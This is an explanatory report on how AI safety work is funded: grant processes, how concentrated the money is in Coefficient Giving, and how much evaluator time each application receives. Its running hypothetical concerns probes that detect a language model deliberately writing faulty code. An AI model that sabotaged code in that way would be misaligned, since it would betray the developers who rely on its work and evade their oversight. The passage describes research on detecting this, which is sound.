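# Grantmaker capacity and dependence on a few funders in AI safety

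## Who funds AI safety work, and how is a grant decided?

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or by acting in ways their developers did not intend. Part of the work is technical, such as alignment research, which the UK AI Security Institute describes in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* as the study of how to build and deploy AI that follows human intent and stays under human control. Another part, usually called AI governance, concerns laws, company policies and international agreements.

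Companies that build AI do some AI safety work themselves. Nonprofits, university groups and independent researchers do much of the rest, and they rely largely on grants because few of them have anything to sell. According to *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a guide from the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, most of the organisations on its job board are largely grant-funded, as is 80,000 Hours. 80,000 Hours' main funder is Coefficient Giving, which is also the largest funder of AI safety.

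Coefficient Giving (2025) explains in economic terms why the market leaves this gap. A company at the frontier collects the rewards of a more capable system quickly, while the risks are uncertain and distant, and fall mostly on other people. Competition therefore pushes each company to spend less on safety than would be good for everyone. Although Coefficient Giving advises philanthropists and so has an interest in making this argument, economists commonly use the same reasoning to explain pollution.

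Most of the philanthropic money comes through that one funder, and a small number of people evaluate applicants' projects. How thoroughly they can check applicants' claims depends on the grantmaking process.

### The kinds of funder

The largest funder, Coefficient Giving, is strictly speaking an adviser. Most of the money still comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient Giving began as a partnership between Good Ventures and GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, and became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). Until 18 November 2025 it was called Open Philanthropy, the name older sources use. For most of its history its people had worked "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures" (Coefficient Giving, *The Story Behind Our New Name*, 2025), and the leadership wanted a name that would signal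 to other donors that it was open to working with them too.

Longview Philanthropy advises several wealthy donors. Its staff design giving strategies and recommend grants, and they also run some funds at their own discretion.

A pooled fund collects donations from many people, including small donors, and its managers choose the grants. The Long-Term Future Fund worked this way from 2017 until it closed in August 2026, after making more than 820 grants (Lundin, *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, 2026). Its managers were mostly part-time, on the idea that people who spend most of their week running organisations or doing research should judge such work better than full-time grantmakers (*Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, 2026). The drawback was that a stream of small grants needs steady attention. The successor, the Transformative AI Fund, has a full-time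 team, while some of the old managers planned to continue part-time at the AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund) and elsewhere.

For its 2025 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund organised twelve evaluators to assess applications on behalf of the donor Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. They used a method called the S-process, which combines their separate judgements. On Manifund, an open platform, applicants post proposals publicly and "regrantors" make grants at their own discretion.

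Governments also fund some of the work. The UK government's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 and announced its first 60 grants in February 2026. OpenAI and philanthropic funders contributed to the project as well. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* puts OpenAI's share at £5.6 million of the £27 million total. The programme has since closed to applications, and the institute's *The Alignment Project* calls a similar one in 2026 unlikely, though the institute expects to run other academic grants.

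### Who owns the money and who recommends the grant

In most of these arrangements, the person who studies a project does not own the money that would fund it. At Coefficient Giving, the two roles are legally separate. According to its *Our Structure*, the staff who investigate grants work for Coefficient Giving LLC, which makes no grants. Other bodies award the money, including the Good Ventures Foundation and a public charity called Coefficient Giving Advisors. Before Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving, Good Ventures had no full-time staff and relied on recommendations from Open Philanthropy and GiveWell.

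Tuna chairs the LLC's board and Moskovitz sits on it, but these owners and the other paying bodies almost never reverse a recommendation. According to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, over 99.5% of the grants that its leadership conditionally approved were later funded, and in most of the exceptions the grantee had asked to cancel or postpone. An applicant's chances therefore depend mainly on the staff's earlier decision.

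Donors can still limit which projects staff propose. Julian Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, writes that funders sometimes have firm preferences against projects a grantmaker would like to support. Hazell spent two and a half years on Coefficient Giving's AI governance team and did not find this a large problem there, but knows others who had much more trouble with it. Tallinn's role is more explicit. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, he could make final adjustments in the 2025 round after the evaluators had finished.

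### Theory of change and the impact story

In a hypothetical application, an independent researcher asks for $60,000 to spend six months on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network. She plans to train probes, simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activity, to detect when the model is deliberately writing faulty code.

The project's theory of change is the chain of steps from her work to its benefit. The probes must first work on the small models she can afford to study. The method must then work on large commercial models, and a company must decide to install the probes. Finally, the probes must catch sabotage that an engineer reading the code would have missed. Her impact story is her own account of this chain and why it matters.

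The benefit described so far would come from the research result, so it is direct impact. She might add that the grant would train her for a job on a company's safety team, or that her paper would persuade a company to take monitoring seriously. These benefits are indirect impact. If the probes fail, the first step toward direct impact fails, but the grant might still have indirect benefits.

Funders take indirect impact seriously, and they have reason to. EA Funds' *Grantmaking approach*, from the organisation that housed the Long-Term Future Fund, tells donors that most of a grant's impact can sometimes come from its indirect effects. Open Philanthropy's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* sought projects that help new people enter the field. The favourite success story is MATS, a research training programme. Hazell quotes Coefficient Giving's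 chief executive, Alexander Berger, as saying that MATS was a side project by students when it received a first grant of $250,000 in 2019, that its first cohort had five fellows, and that it now runs several cohorts a year of around 100. MATS reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security, but this self-reported figure doesn't show how many would have entered the field anyway.

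### One application, from form to payment

Suppose the researcher applies to a pooled fund that works like the ARM Fund. She starts with a form, where her explanation of the project's impact already matters. ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process* lists a clear theory of change first among its criteria, though the fund's managers will support a project with a vaguer one if they think well enough of it. Larger funders often ask for less at this stage. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for technical safety research, which listed 21 areas for funding in 2025, began with a 300-word expression of interest.

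The next step is triage, a quick reading to drop applications that stand little chance. The Alignment Project's assessors used it to cut more than 800 applications to 101. Assessors have little information at this stage beyond the application itself, so one who doesn't know interpretability will probably accept a claim of novelty, even when a specialist might notice that another group has already tried the same probes.

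If her application passes triage, a main evaluator handles it. At the ARM Fund this person, called the principal investigator, writes up the application's benefits, drawbacks and cost and scores it from −5 to +5. At the Long-Term Future Fund the equivalent manager often interviewed the applicant, and sometimes read earlier work or consulted an outside expert. This stage is the best opportunity to test the first two links of her chain, provided the evaluator has the background, as some do. Jake Mendel, a programme officer at Coefficient Giving, was previously a research scientist at Apollo Research, a lab that studies AI safety, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*. Coefficient Giving also admitted in its technical call that its choice of research areas leaned towards those its evaluators already knew. For small grants under that call, a written proposal and a short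 video call would usually be enough for a decision.

The evaluator may also contact references. 80,000 Hours warns that applicants "may skew the data to improve their chances", so grantmakers look for former colleagues or neutral experts who can judge the applicant's output. Tom Barnes, a fund manager at the EA Infrastructure Fund (a sister of the Long-Term Future Fund), lists missing references as a common mistake, because the claims in an application are hard to verify without a third party. A former supervisor can confirm that our researcher finishes what she starts, but may not know whether a company would install her probes.

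At the ARM Fund, the other managers may then read the application and the principal investigator's assessment and add their own scores. The project passes if the average clears a threshold, which the fund puts at between 2.5 and 3. If the principal investigator gives +4 and three colleagues give +3, +2 and +2, the average is 2.75, so funding for the applicant's six months of work depends on where in that range the threshold is. The scores are not fully independent, since the colleagues read the first assessment before giving theirs.

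At Coefficient Giving, a manager and senior leaders give the second opinion, typically within a week or two and without further input from the applicant. Hazell describes the investigator's job at this stage as translating the case for people who lack the time or context to look into it themselves, and arguing for it. The approvers read the investigator's version of the applicant's impact story, so they have little chance of finding a weak link that the investigator accepted.

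After approval comes due diligence, which is mostly a legal check. ARM Fund reviewers look at matters such as charity law, and almost every approved application passes. Nobody reconsiders at this stage whether the probes will work. Payment then comes fairly quickly. In 2024, the median individual on Coefficient Giving's list was paid 22 days after approval, compared with 76 days for the median university outside the United States. Check-ins are commonly held every six months, so a project of this length might have one at about the time it ends.

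Public funders can build in more checks. The UK AI Security Institute reported that for an earlier UK scheme, the Systemic AI Safety Grants, more than 150 external reviewers narrowed over 300 applications to 82, which an expert panel then assessed. In the Alignment Project, staff helped shortlisted applicants sharpen their theories of change before expert reviewers saw the full proposals, so the specialists judged a case for impact that the funder had helped to improve. Payment terms can also serve as a check. According to the institute's *Grants*, researchers funded by its Challenge Fund are normally paid monthly in arrears and must report against milestones.

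### Passive and active grantmaking

The researcher's case involves only passive grantmaking, in which someone evaluates a proposal after it arrives. The work is more active than the name suggests. Hazell points out that a grantmaker can ask for a different budget, make the second half of a grant conditional on milestones, or give feedback on the theory of change.

In active grantmaking, a grantmaker spots a gap, sketches a project to fill it and looks for someone to run it. Hazell did a version of this at Coefficient Giving by suggesting that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, start a fellowship in practical policy skills. The institute had already considered the idea, and the advice and a grant persuaded it to go ahead. In such grants, much of the theory of change comes from the grantmaker, who knows the reasoning thoroughly but is badly placed to judge it impartially.

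Requests for proposals fall between the two: the funder describes what it wants, and applicants propose projects. They also take up the same staff's time. Coefficient Giving closed its *Request for Proposals* for AI governance in January 2026 because it wanted staff to spend more time finding and filling gaps themselves. Lundin, who heads the Transformative AI Fund, argues for keeping applications open because funders who start from their own view of what should exist will miss projects that nobody thought to ask for. Lundin expects such projects to make up a meaningful share of the fund's best grants, but the fund is too new for there to be evidence of this.

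### Scarce time and concentrated money

In AI safety, grant evaluators usually have little time for each project, and most of the money comes from one source. These conditions are easy to confuse, but either could exist without the other.

If the dominant funder hired a hundred specialists, someone would test the researcher's claims about her probes properly. But if that funder turned her down, she would still have no other funder of similar size to try. If the same money were divided among fifty donors, each with one part-time adviser, she could apply to another after each rejection, but perhaps none of them would ever find out whether the method can do what she says.

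When evaluators are short of time, they can verify less and must rely more on the applicant's word. When funding is concentrated, a single refusal hurts an applicant more, and every applicant has a reason to learn one funder's tastes. More reviewers would ease the time shortage, and more donors would make applicants less dependent on one funder. More reviewers would also help attract donors, who, Hazell argues, give more readily when there are skilled grantmakers to find and vet projects.

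## How much of the money comes from one funder?

Coefficient Giving accounts for about 72% of the money that thirteen of the main AI safety funders donated in 2025 and 54% of what they are expected to donate in 2026, based on figures in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). The field has hundreds of funders, but most of them are small. At the start of November 2026, Trace, Manifund's grants database, held about $3.5 billion in grants from more than 800 funders. Part of that total is a rough estimate because not every funder reports what it gives (*Announcing Trace*).

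### What the thirteen funders give

The table shows the bulletin's amounts in millions of dollars, with the basis for each 2026 figure.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 | Basis for the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | Forecast by a managing director |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Estimate from over $130 million in grants nearing completion in June |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | Target in hiring materials, since taken down |
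| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | Stated maximum across all its focus areas |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 | Plan in a job posting |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | Results of its main 2026 round |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | Expected size of its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 | Private communication |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | Estimate, with no published total |
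| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 11 | Grants up to 1 November, extended to a full year |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | 10 | One year's part of a €50 million pledge |
| Manifund | 6 | 8 | Donations up to 1 November, extended to a full year |
| Transformative AI Fund | 1.2 | 4 | Money left over from the Long-Term Future Fund |
| Total | 566.2 | 1,852 | |

The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, also funds animal welfare, so its $100 million may overstate what it gives to AI safety. Astralis pools money from more than a dozen donors, and the Tactical Opportunities Fund pools money for urgent grants. Lightcone Commons runs grant rounds with its own version of the S-process. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, mostly supports academics. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, began making grants at scale in 2026.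 The German investor Jan Beckers backs the GTR fund.

The 2025 figures are more reliable. The amounts for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Manifund and the Long-Term Future Fund (listed in the Transformative AI Fund's row) come from the funders' own records. Longview's comes from a staff member's post, Schmidt's comes from a programme announcement, and the Tactical Opportunities Fund's is an estimate.

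Manifund's figure for Coefficient Giving is the sum of two public grant lists, $324.3 million from the Navigating Transformative AI Fund and $85.0 million from the GCR Opportunities Fund. GCR stands for global catastrophic risks, so some of the $85.0 million may have gone to work outside AI. Coefficient Giving also privately reported a figure of over $400 million for 2025 to 80,000 Hours. However, Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts that year's commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding at $351 million. With $351 million in the table, Coefficient Giving's share would still be 69%.

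The $1 billion figure for 2026 comes from *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (Muehlhauser 2026). Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient Giving, expected about that much in AI grants from Good Ventures alone, and more from dozens of other donors whom Coefficient Giving advises. In September, Coefficient Giving reported that it was on track to commit over $1 billion. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger 2026) also reports over $1 billion for 2025, but that figure covers all causes, including global health and farm animal welfare.

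### The share and the effective number

Coefficient Giving's share in 2025 is 409 divided by 566.2, or 72%. For 2026, 1,000 divided by 1,852 gives 54%.

The effective number of funders reflects how all the money is divided, not just the largest funder's share. It equals 1 divided by the sum of the squares of the funders' shares, with each share written as a decimal. Thirteen funders that each gave the same amount would have an effective number of 13.

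The effective number of funders, which is 1 divided by the sum of the funders' squared shares, rises from about 1.85 in 2025 to about 3.0 in 2026. In 2025, Coefficient Giving's squared share is 0.722 × 0.722, or 0.522. Longview adds 0.011 and the other six funders with a 2025 amount add 0.008, for a sum of 0.541. In 2026, Coefficient Giving contributes 0.292, the OpenAI Foundation 0.018, Longview 0.012 and the remaining ten funders 0.008, for a sum of 0.330.

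The field in 2026 is therefore about as concentrated as it would be with three equal funders. The comparison is loose, because an applicant rejected by one of three equal funders could try two more of the same size. In 2026, the next largest funder after Coefficient Giving is a quarter of its size.

A few new small funds would barely change the effective number of funders. It can't exceed 1 divided by the square of the largest funder's share, however the other funders divide the rest. That ceiling was 1.92 in 2025 and is 3.43 in 2026. Six new funds with $3 million each would raise the 2026 effective number by less than 0.1, though they might matter a great deal to their applicants.

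Funding from outside Coefficient Giving has nevertheless grown quickly, from $157 million to an expected $852 million. Most of it comes from organisations with a long record in the field. The July edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* noted that the big funders, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, had been active for years, and that AI's growing prominence had not yet brought in much money from newly persuaded donors.

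AI safety funding was already concentrated in 2023. McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* (2023, updated January 2025) estimated that Open Philanthropy spent about $46 million on AI safety that year, the Survival and Flourishing Fund $30 million and the Long-Term Future Fund $4.3 million. Open Philanthropy's share of the three amounts combined is 57%. The 57%, 72% and 54% figures don't establish a trend, because McAleese covered fewer funders and sorted the grants differently. In October 2025, a month before it was renamed Coefficient Giving, Open Philanthropy described itself and Good Ventures as "a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding".

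### How far the estimates could be wrong

Part of the fall in Coefficient Giving's share from 72% to 54% comes from gaps in the table. Astralis and the GTR fund both made grants before 2026, but the table has amounts for them only for 2026. Astralis raised and deployed more than $30 million in its first 18 months. If all $30 million were counted in 2025, Coefficient Giving's share that year would be 69% and the effective number 2.0. If both funders were left out of both years, its 2026 share would be 57% and the effective number 2.7. Concentration still falls under either adjustment, but by less.

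Two uncertain amounts affect Coefficient Giving's 2026 share more. By 1 November the OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of the AI grants it was finalising in June. Without its $250 million, the share would be 62%. The July edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* put Longview at about $350 million by doubling its growth over the first half of the year. Using that figure instead of the current $200 million would lower the share to 50%. A range of 50% to 62% therefore describes the 2026 share better than a single number.

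Long grants make it harder to compare years, because Coefficient Giving counts commitments and grantees will spend some of the 2026 money well after that year. Redwood Research, a technical safety lab, will receive more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, will receive $68 million over three. Together these grants add about $138 million to the 2026 commitments, but spread evenly they amount to about $58 million a year. Coefficient Giving's share of what grantees spend in 2026 may therefore be smaller than its share of the money committed that year.

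Unpublished grants could raise Coefficient Giving's share. In 2025, a commenter on *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* (Jacco, 2025) suggested that Open Philanthropy's database might be missing as much as half of that year's spending on catastrophic risks. If the 2025 amount in the table were doubled, Coefficient Giving's share would be 84%. A gap that large now looks unlikely, because Coefficient Giving has since added more grants from that year, and the total it shared privately with 80,000 Hours is close to the public one. 80,000 Hours also looked into private grants across the field and judged them to be a small share of funding.

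Jacco measured all funding connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of helping others, including global health and animal welfare as well as AI safety. Coefficient Giving's position differs a good deal between these causes. According to *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, it is the predominant or only funder in farm animal welfare, whereas global health has the much larger Gates Foundation. Its share of all effective altruism funding is therefore not a reliable estimate of its share of AI safety funding.

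### Company and government money

The table leaves out most of what companies and governments spend. Nvidia, for example, committed computing time worth $250 million over five years to safety and security research in the United Kingdom. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports more than $5 million for 11 projects from a fund that AI companies set up. The table also omits the UK's Alignment Project, though two funders in the table, Schmidt Sciences and the Tactical Opportunities Fund, supplied some of its money.

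AI companies' spending on their own safety teams is probably much larger, but hard to measure. McAleese estimated it at about $32 million for 2023, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. The estimate multiplies the likely size of the teams at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Conjecture by typical salaries, then roughly doubles the result to cover other costs. McAleese put academic funding at another $11 million, mostly from a US National Science Foundation programme to which Open Philanthropy had contributed. Including both amounts in the total lowers Open Philanthropy's 2023 share from 57% to 37%. These estimates are too old to apply to 2026, but they show how much that share depends on what counts as funding.

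The narrower measure is more useful to an independent researcher or a nonprofit, because nobody outside a company can apply for its salary budget. Much of the philanthropic money is also hard to apply for. Only $142 million (8%) of the $1,852 million expected in 2026 comes from funders that Manifund lists as taking general applications. Another $710 million comes from funders that have neither general applications nor an open request for proposals. Macroscopic accepts emails but doesn't answer most proposals. Coefficient Giving has open calls for some kinds of work but finds most of its grants through its own research.

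### Technical research, policy and small grants

Critics have argued that Open Philanthropy played a smaller role in technical safety than people assumed. One wrote that it had given surprisingly little support to technical work in recent years, with perhaps one full-time grantmaker. Peter Favaloro, who made technical grants there, partly agreed, saying a shortage of grantmakers had limited the work. Favaloro added that when the organisation looked for projects it had missed, it found surprisingly few that were excellent and ready to start.

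The objection is fair for those years, when a large part of the money went to training and policy. But technical safety was a small field, so Open Philanthropy could still have been its largest funder with modest amounts. By 2026 the amounts are no longer modest. Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. That grant and Redwood's come to more than $230 million, well above the $168 million Coefficient Giving committed in 2024 to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding combined.

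The bulletin doesn't divide the money by type of work, so we can't use it to calculate a comparable share for policy. Policy seems to have a different set of funders, at least outside the United States. Macroscopic's only named AI programme is governance. Astralis concentrates on safety and governance in Europe and on international cooperation in Asia, including China. A think tank in Brussels or Singapore may therefore depend less on Coefficient Giving than an American research lab does.

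In 2025, Coefficient Giving made 45% of the grants among the five funders with a published count, far below its share of the money. Its 232 listed grants averaged about $1.8 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 88 grants averaged $390,000, and the 144 projects that raised money on Manifund received about $41,000 each.

The Long-Term Future Fund used to be important for these smaller requests. *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps*, an appeal from inside the fund, described it as one of the few organisations that comprehensively supported people moving into the field and early-stage researchers outside the major labs. The appeal estimated that $1 million would pay for about ten years of one person's work. The fund made 100 to 200 grants a year through 2024, but only 20 in 2025.

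BlueDot Impact has since taken over much of this work. By 1 November 2026 it had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million, nearly all of them that year. The researcher who wants $60,000 to train probes would probably try BlueDot, Manifund or the Transformative AI Fund first. The table lists all three separately from Coefficient Giving, but BlueDot gets a good part of its money from Coefficient Giving. In 2025 Coefficient Giving gave BlueDot $25.6 million over three years, and in September 2026 it handed BlueDot its own career-transition programme and a grant to run it.

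### Separate funds, shared donors and staff

According to McAleese, about 40% of the Long-Term Future Fund's money in 2022 came from Open Philanthropy and about half from direct donations. Open Philanthropy also paid the entire operating budget of EA Funds, the fund's parent organisation, for at least a year up to 2023.

The two organisations also shared people. In 2023 the chairs of the Long-Term Future Fund and the EA Infrastructure Fund, Asya Bergal and Max Daniel, both worked at Open Philanthropy. Their supervisor there, Claire Zabel, sat on the board of the charity that housed EA Funds and met its head regularly. Open Philanthropy's grants came with few restrictions, and most of the Long-Term Future Fund's money came from other sources, but some fund managers still wanted to give Open Philanthropy's views more weight than its own grantmaker thought necessary.

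That year the two organisations set out to separate. The chairs agreed to step down, and Open Philanthropy replaced its fixed grant with a promise to add $2 for every $1 from other donors, up to $3.5 million per fund over six months. Outside donations now determined how much the funds received, but Open Philanthropy still provided two of every three dollars raised through the match.

Several rows of the 2026 table also contain money from the same source. Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a second donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and is paying for $29 million of the $63 million recommended in its main round. He also planned to put about $5 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons. If both amounts are counted with Coefficient Giving's, and BlueDot's $11 million is removed because Coefficient Giving may have supplied it, the 2026 share rises from 54% to 56% and the effective number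 falls from 3.0 to 2.8. About $2 million of the Long-Term Future Fund's remaining money also appears twice, once under its successor and once under Lightcone Commons. These corrections are small because Coefficient Giving is so much larger than the funds it overlaps with. The overlap is large relative to the smaller funds, with Moskovitz providing 46% of the money for the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round.

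Staff and advisers also still overlap. Lundin heads the Transformative AI Fund and evaluates applications for Lightcone Commons. JueYan Zhang, who runs the Tactical Opportunities Fund, advises Schmidt Sciences on its AI safety programme, as does Ajeya Cotra, who used to make technical grants at Open Philanthropy. Hazell moved from Coefficient Giving to Astralis. People who know several funders can pass on useful information about an applicant's earlier work, but also a poor opinion of the applicant, so a second fund may not judge the application entirely independently.

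## How much evaluator time does an application get?

At the Long-Term Future Fund, which has the best records, an application got about three hours of staff time on average in 2022 and early 2023. Those hours covered every step from the first reading to the final decision, as well as running the fund. Coefficient Giving's staff spend far longer on each grant, but they have delayed or declined some promising proposals because they had no time to look into them.

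### How many people evaluate grants

In March 2026, Hazell estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time staff investigate and recommend AI safety grants worldwide. Hazell spent 20 minutes on the estimate and had low confidence in it. Including programme leaders, advisers and people in related jobs raised the estimate to perhaps 70 to 90.

In November 2026, Manifund listed 140 FTE at the thirteen funders in its bulletin. This is higher than the number of people who evaluate grants, mainly because it includes support staff. Coefficient Giving accounts for 75 of the 140, but only 43 people work on its AI grant teams, and the rest is a share of its operations, communications and partnerships staff. Longview has 18 FTE, with ten people in its AI programme, and at most three of Macroscopic's 11 appear to investigate AI grants.

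Replacing those three figures with 43, 10 and 3, and leaving out the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons, brings the total to 80. Those two funders' listed staff mostly organise the process, while part-time evaluators judge the applications (twelve at the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2026, fifteen at Lightcone Commons). The new total is in the middle of Hazell's wider range. It still includes some managers and support staff (it counts everyone at Astralis, for example), so Hazell's narrower range could also be right.

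### Money and grants per worker

The table divides each funder's expected giving in 2026 by Manifund's staff figure.

| Funder | FTE | 2026 giving per FTE ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 3 | 83 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 1 | 40 |
| Lightcone Commons | 2 | 23 |
| Coefficient Giving | 75 | 13 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 18 | 11 |
| BlueDot Impact | 1 | 11 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 2 | 10 |
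| Macroscopic | 11 | 9 |
| Astralis Foundation | 12 | 8 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 10 | 6 |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | 2 | 5 |
| Manifund | 2 | 4 |
| Transformative AI Fund | 1 | 4 |
| All thirteen | 140 | 13 |

The OpenAI Foundation's figure is probably too high, because Manifund could count only the three people the foundation has publicly named. Coefficient Giving's figure rises to $23 million if we count only the 43 people on its AI grant teams. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Muehlhauser told potential applicants to Coefficient Giving that a new grantmaker would likely move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million.

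Money per worker is a poor measure of how closely anyone examines a grant, because grants differ so much in size. Coefficient Giving made 232 grants in 2025, about five for each current member of its AI grant teams. On Manifund, 144 projects raised money that year, or 72 per worker, although donors and regrantors made most of the decisions.

BlueDot made about 1,250 grants in the first ten months of 2026, and Manifund estimates that the equivalent of one full-time employee works on them. At 1,800 hours a year, that would allow 1.2 hours for each grant if no time went to rejected applications. Either BlueDot's checks are very light or more people do the work than Manifund estimates. Light checks would suit much of what BlueDot funds, because its Rapid Grants average about $3,000. The form for these takes about 15 minutes to fill in, and applicants wait five days on average for a decision.

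### The Long-Term Future Fund's workload

Much of what we know about the workload of the Long-Term Future Fund's part-time managers comes from *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (Bergal, 2023).

When Bergal joined in June 2020, the fund had five managers and ran three rounds a year. Bergal became chair in February 2021 and then pushed for rolling applications, which let anyone apply at any time. In 2020 the fund received 211 applications and made 34 grants worth about $1.3 million. From March 2022 to March 2023 it received 878 applications and made 263 grants worth about $9.1 million.

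The success rate for applications rose from 16% to 30% while the workload quadrupled. Hurried managers may have let weaker projects through, but the fund had also lowered its funding bar (the expected value per dollar below which it declined a project), which would have raised the success rate even if managers had been as careful as before. Zhang (2023) writes in *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)* that the fund was clearly shorter of money than Open Philanthropy before about 2021, then tried to match Open Philanthropy's bar in 2021 and 2022.

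The managers generally worked 3 to 10 hours a week for the fund. The fund asked for at least five, but Bergal says people worked less in practice. Turnover was high because managers wanted to concentrate on their main jobs. EA Funds had one full-time employee.

By default, one manager evaluated each application and the chair then checked the result. One answer in Zhang's thread gives about two or three evaluators per application, with more for large grants and close decisions. The two accounts mostly agree if that number includes the chair.

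The managers saved time elsewhere by talking to each other less. Bergal thought the fund's culture had changed from a "lively epistemic forum" to a "solitary grantmaking machine". The fund also stopped requiring detailed public reports on its grants, and rejected applicants rarely got feedback. This made mistakes harder to catch, because fewer colleagues, donors and applicants saw a manager's reasoning.

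### Response times

Between January 2022 and April 2023, the fund's median response time was 29 days. The mean over the fund's whole history was 54 days, although Bergal warns that this figure is very unstable. The gap suggests that a few applicants waited much longer than the rest. The fund missed some applicants' deadlines, and Bergal changed the application form to encourage people with urgent requests to also apply elsewhere.

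People disagreed about how bad this was. One critic in Zhang's thread pointed out that the fund still promised an answer within eight weeks on its website, and thought that a fund unable to manage this should perhaps give way to a better one. A fund manager replied that applicants made similar complaints about Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview. Someone with long experience of nonprofit fundraising guessed that two months was faster than 80% of institutional funders. The fund was clearly slower than it had promised, but nobody had comparable figures for the other AI safety funders, so we can't tell whether it was unusually slow.

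When an applicant waits 29 days, the application spends most of that time in a queue. In 2023 the queue grew longer because the fund was short of money and was holding some applications it would previously have approved, in case more donations arrived. To judge how carefully managers could examine an application, we therefore need to estimate the hours they had.

### Three hours per application

According to a reply in Zhang's thread, the fund's capacity was around 1.5 FTE. If a full-time person works 1,800 hours a year (45 weeks of 40 hours), the fund had about 2,700 hours, or about 3.1 hours for each of its 878 applications.

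All three numbers are uncertain. The 1.5 FTE is an insider's rough figure from September 2023, six months after the period in which the fund counted 878 applications. It equals 60 hours a week, or twelve managers working five hours each, which is plausible for this fund but perhaps a little high. The number of applications also depends on the period. The fund evaluated just over 1,000 between January 2022 and April 2023, or about 750 a year.

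Hazell spent about a third of the job at Coefficient Giving on work other than grantmaking, such as advising grantees and hiring. The table shows how the result changes with each assumption.

| Assumptions | Hours per application |
|---|---|
| 1.5 FTE, 878 applications | 3.1 |
| 1 FTE, 878 applications | 2.1 |
| 2 FTE, 878 applications | 4.1 |
| 1.5 FTE, 750 applications | 3.6 |
| 1.5 FTE, 878 applications, a third of the time on other work | 2.1 |

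The average is therefore between two and four hours under any of these assumptions. Promising applications would have received more than the average because managers could reject weak ones quickly. If a third of the 2,700 hours went to other work, and managers spent half an hour on each application in the weaker half, the other 439 applications would have received about 3.6 hours each.

The researcher who wants $60,000 to train probes would probably be in that group. In about three and a half hours, an evaluator could read her proposal, look through her earlier work, talk to her for 45 minutes, contact a reference and write a recommendation. That would leave almost no time to find out whether another team had already tried the same probes.

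Applications probably got more time in 2020. Five managers working five hours a week for 45 weeks would have had 1,125 hours for 211 applications, or 5.3 hours each. This estimate is less certain than the later one because it depends entirely on the assumed five hours a week. At three hours a week, each application would have got 3.2 hours, and at ten, 10.7.

Even then, the managers thought some kinds of checking would take too long. In *Long-Term Future Fund* (2020), a public question-and-answer thread, one manager said that many grants were too small to justify a detailed evaluation afterwards. Another, Oliver Habryka, was reluctant to write forecasts for each grant and later compare them with the results. In Habryka's experience with the forum LessWrong, a useful set of forecasts took at least 5 to 10 hours to write, longer than the fund later had for an entire application.

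### Why small grants take more time per dollar

A request for $50,000 and a request for $5 million both need someone to read the proposal, talk to the applicant, contact references and write up a recommendation. An evaluator will spend longer on the larger request, but not a hundred times longer.

The Long-Term Future Fund used about 2,700 hours to give away $9.1 million, or roughly 300 hours per million dollars. At Coefficient Giving, 43 people working 1,800 hours each have 77,400 hours a year, or 77 hours for each million of the $1 billion it has to give in 2026. The same staff would have had 189 hours per million in 2025, when Coefficient Giving gave $409 million. The smaller fund used more time per dollar than either figure for Coefficient Giving.

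The comparison reverses when we count hours per grant. The Long-Term Future Fund had about 10 hours of staff time for each grant it made, including time spent on rejected applications. Coefficient Giving's 77,400 hours, divided by its 232 grants in 2025, come to more than 300 hours per grant. That is probably too high, because the AI teams may have been smaller in 2025 and their members also develop strategy and advise grantees. But even a third of that figure would be about ten times the Long-Term Future Fund's.

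Small grants take more evaluator time once rejected applications are counted. In 2026, grantmaking.ai, a new programme housed at Manifund, received 581 applications for a $1 million pool and funded 33 of them. At three hours per application, evaluating them all would have taken one person almost a year.

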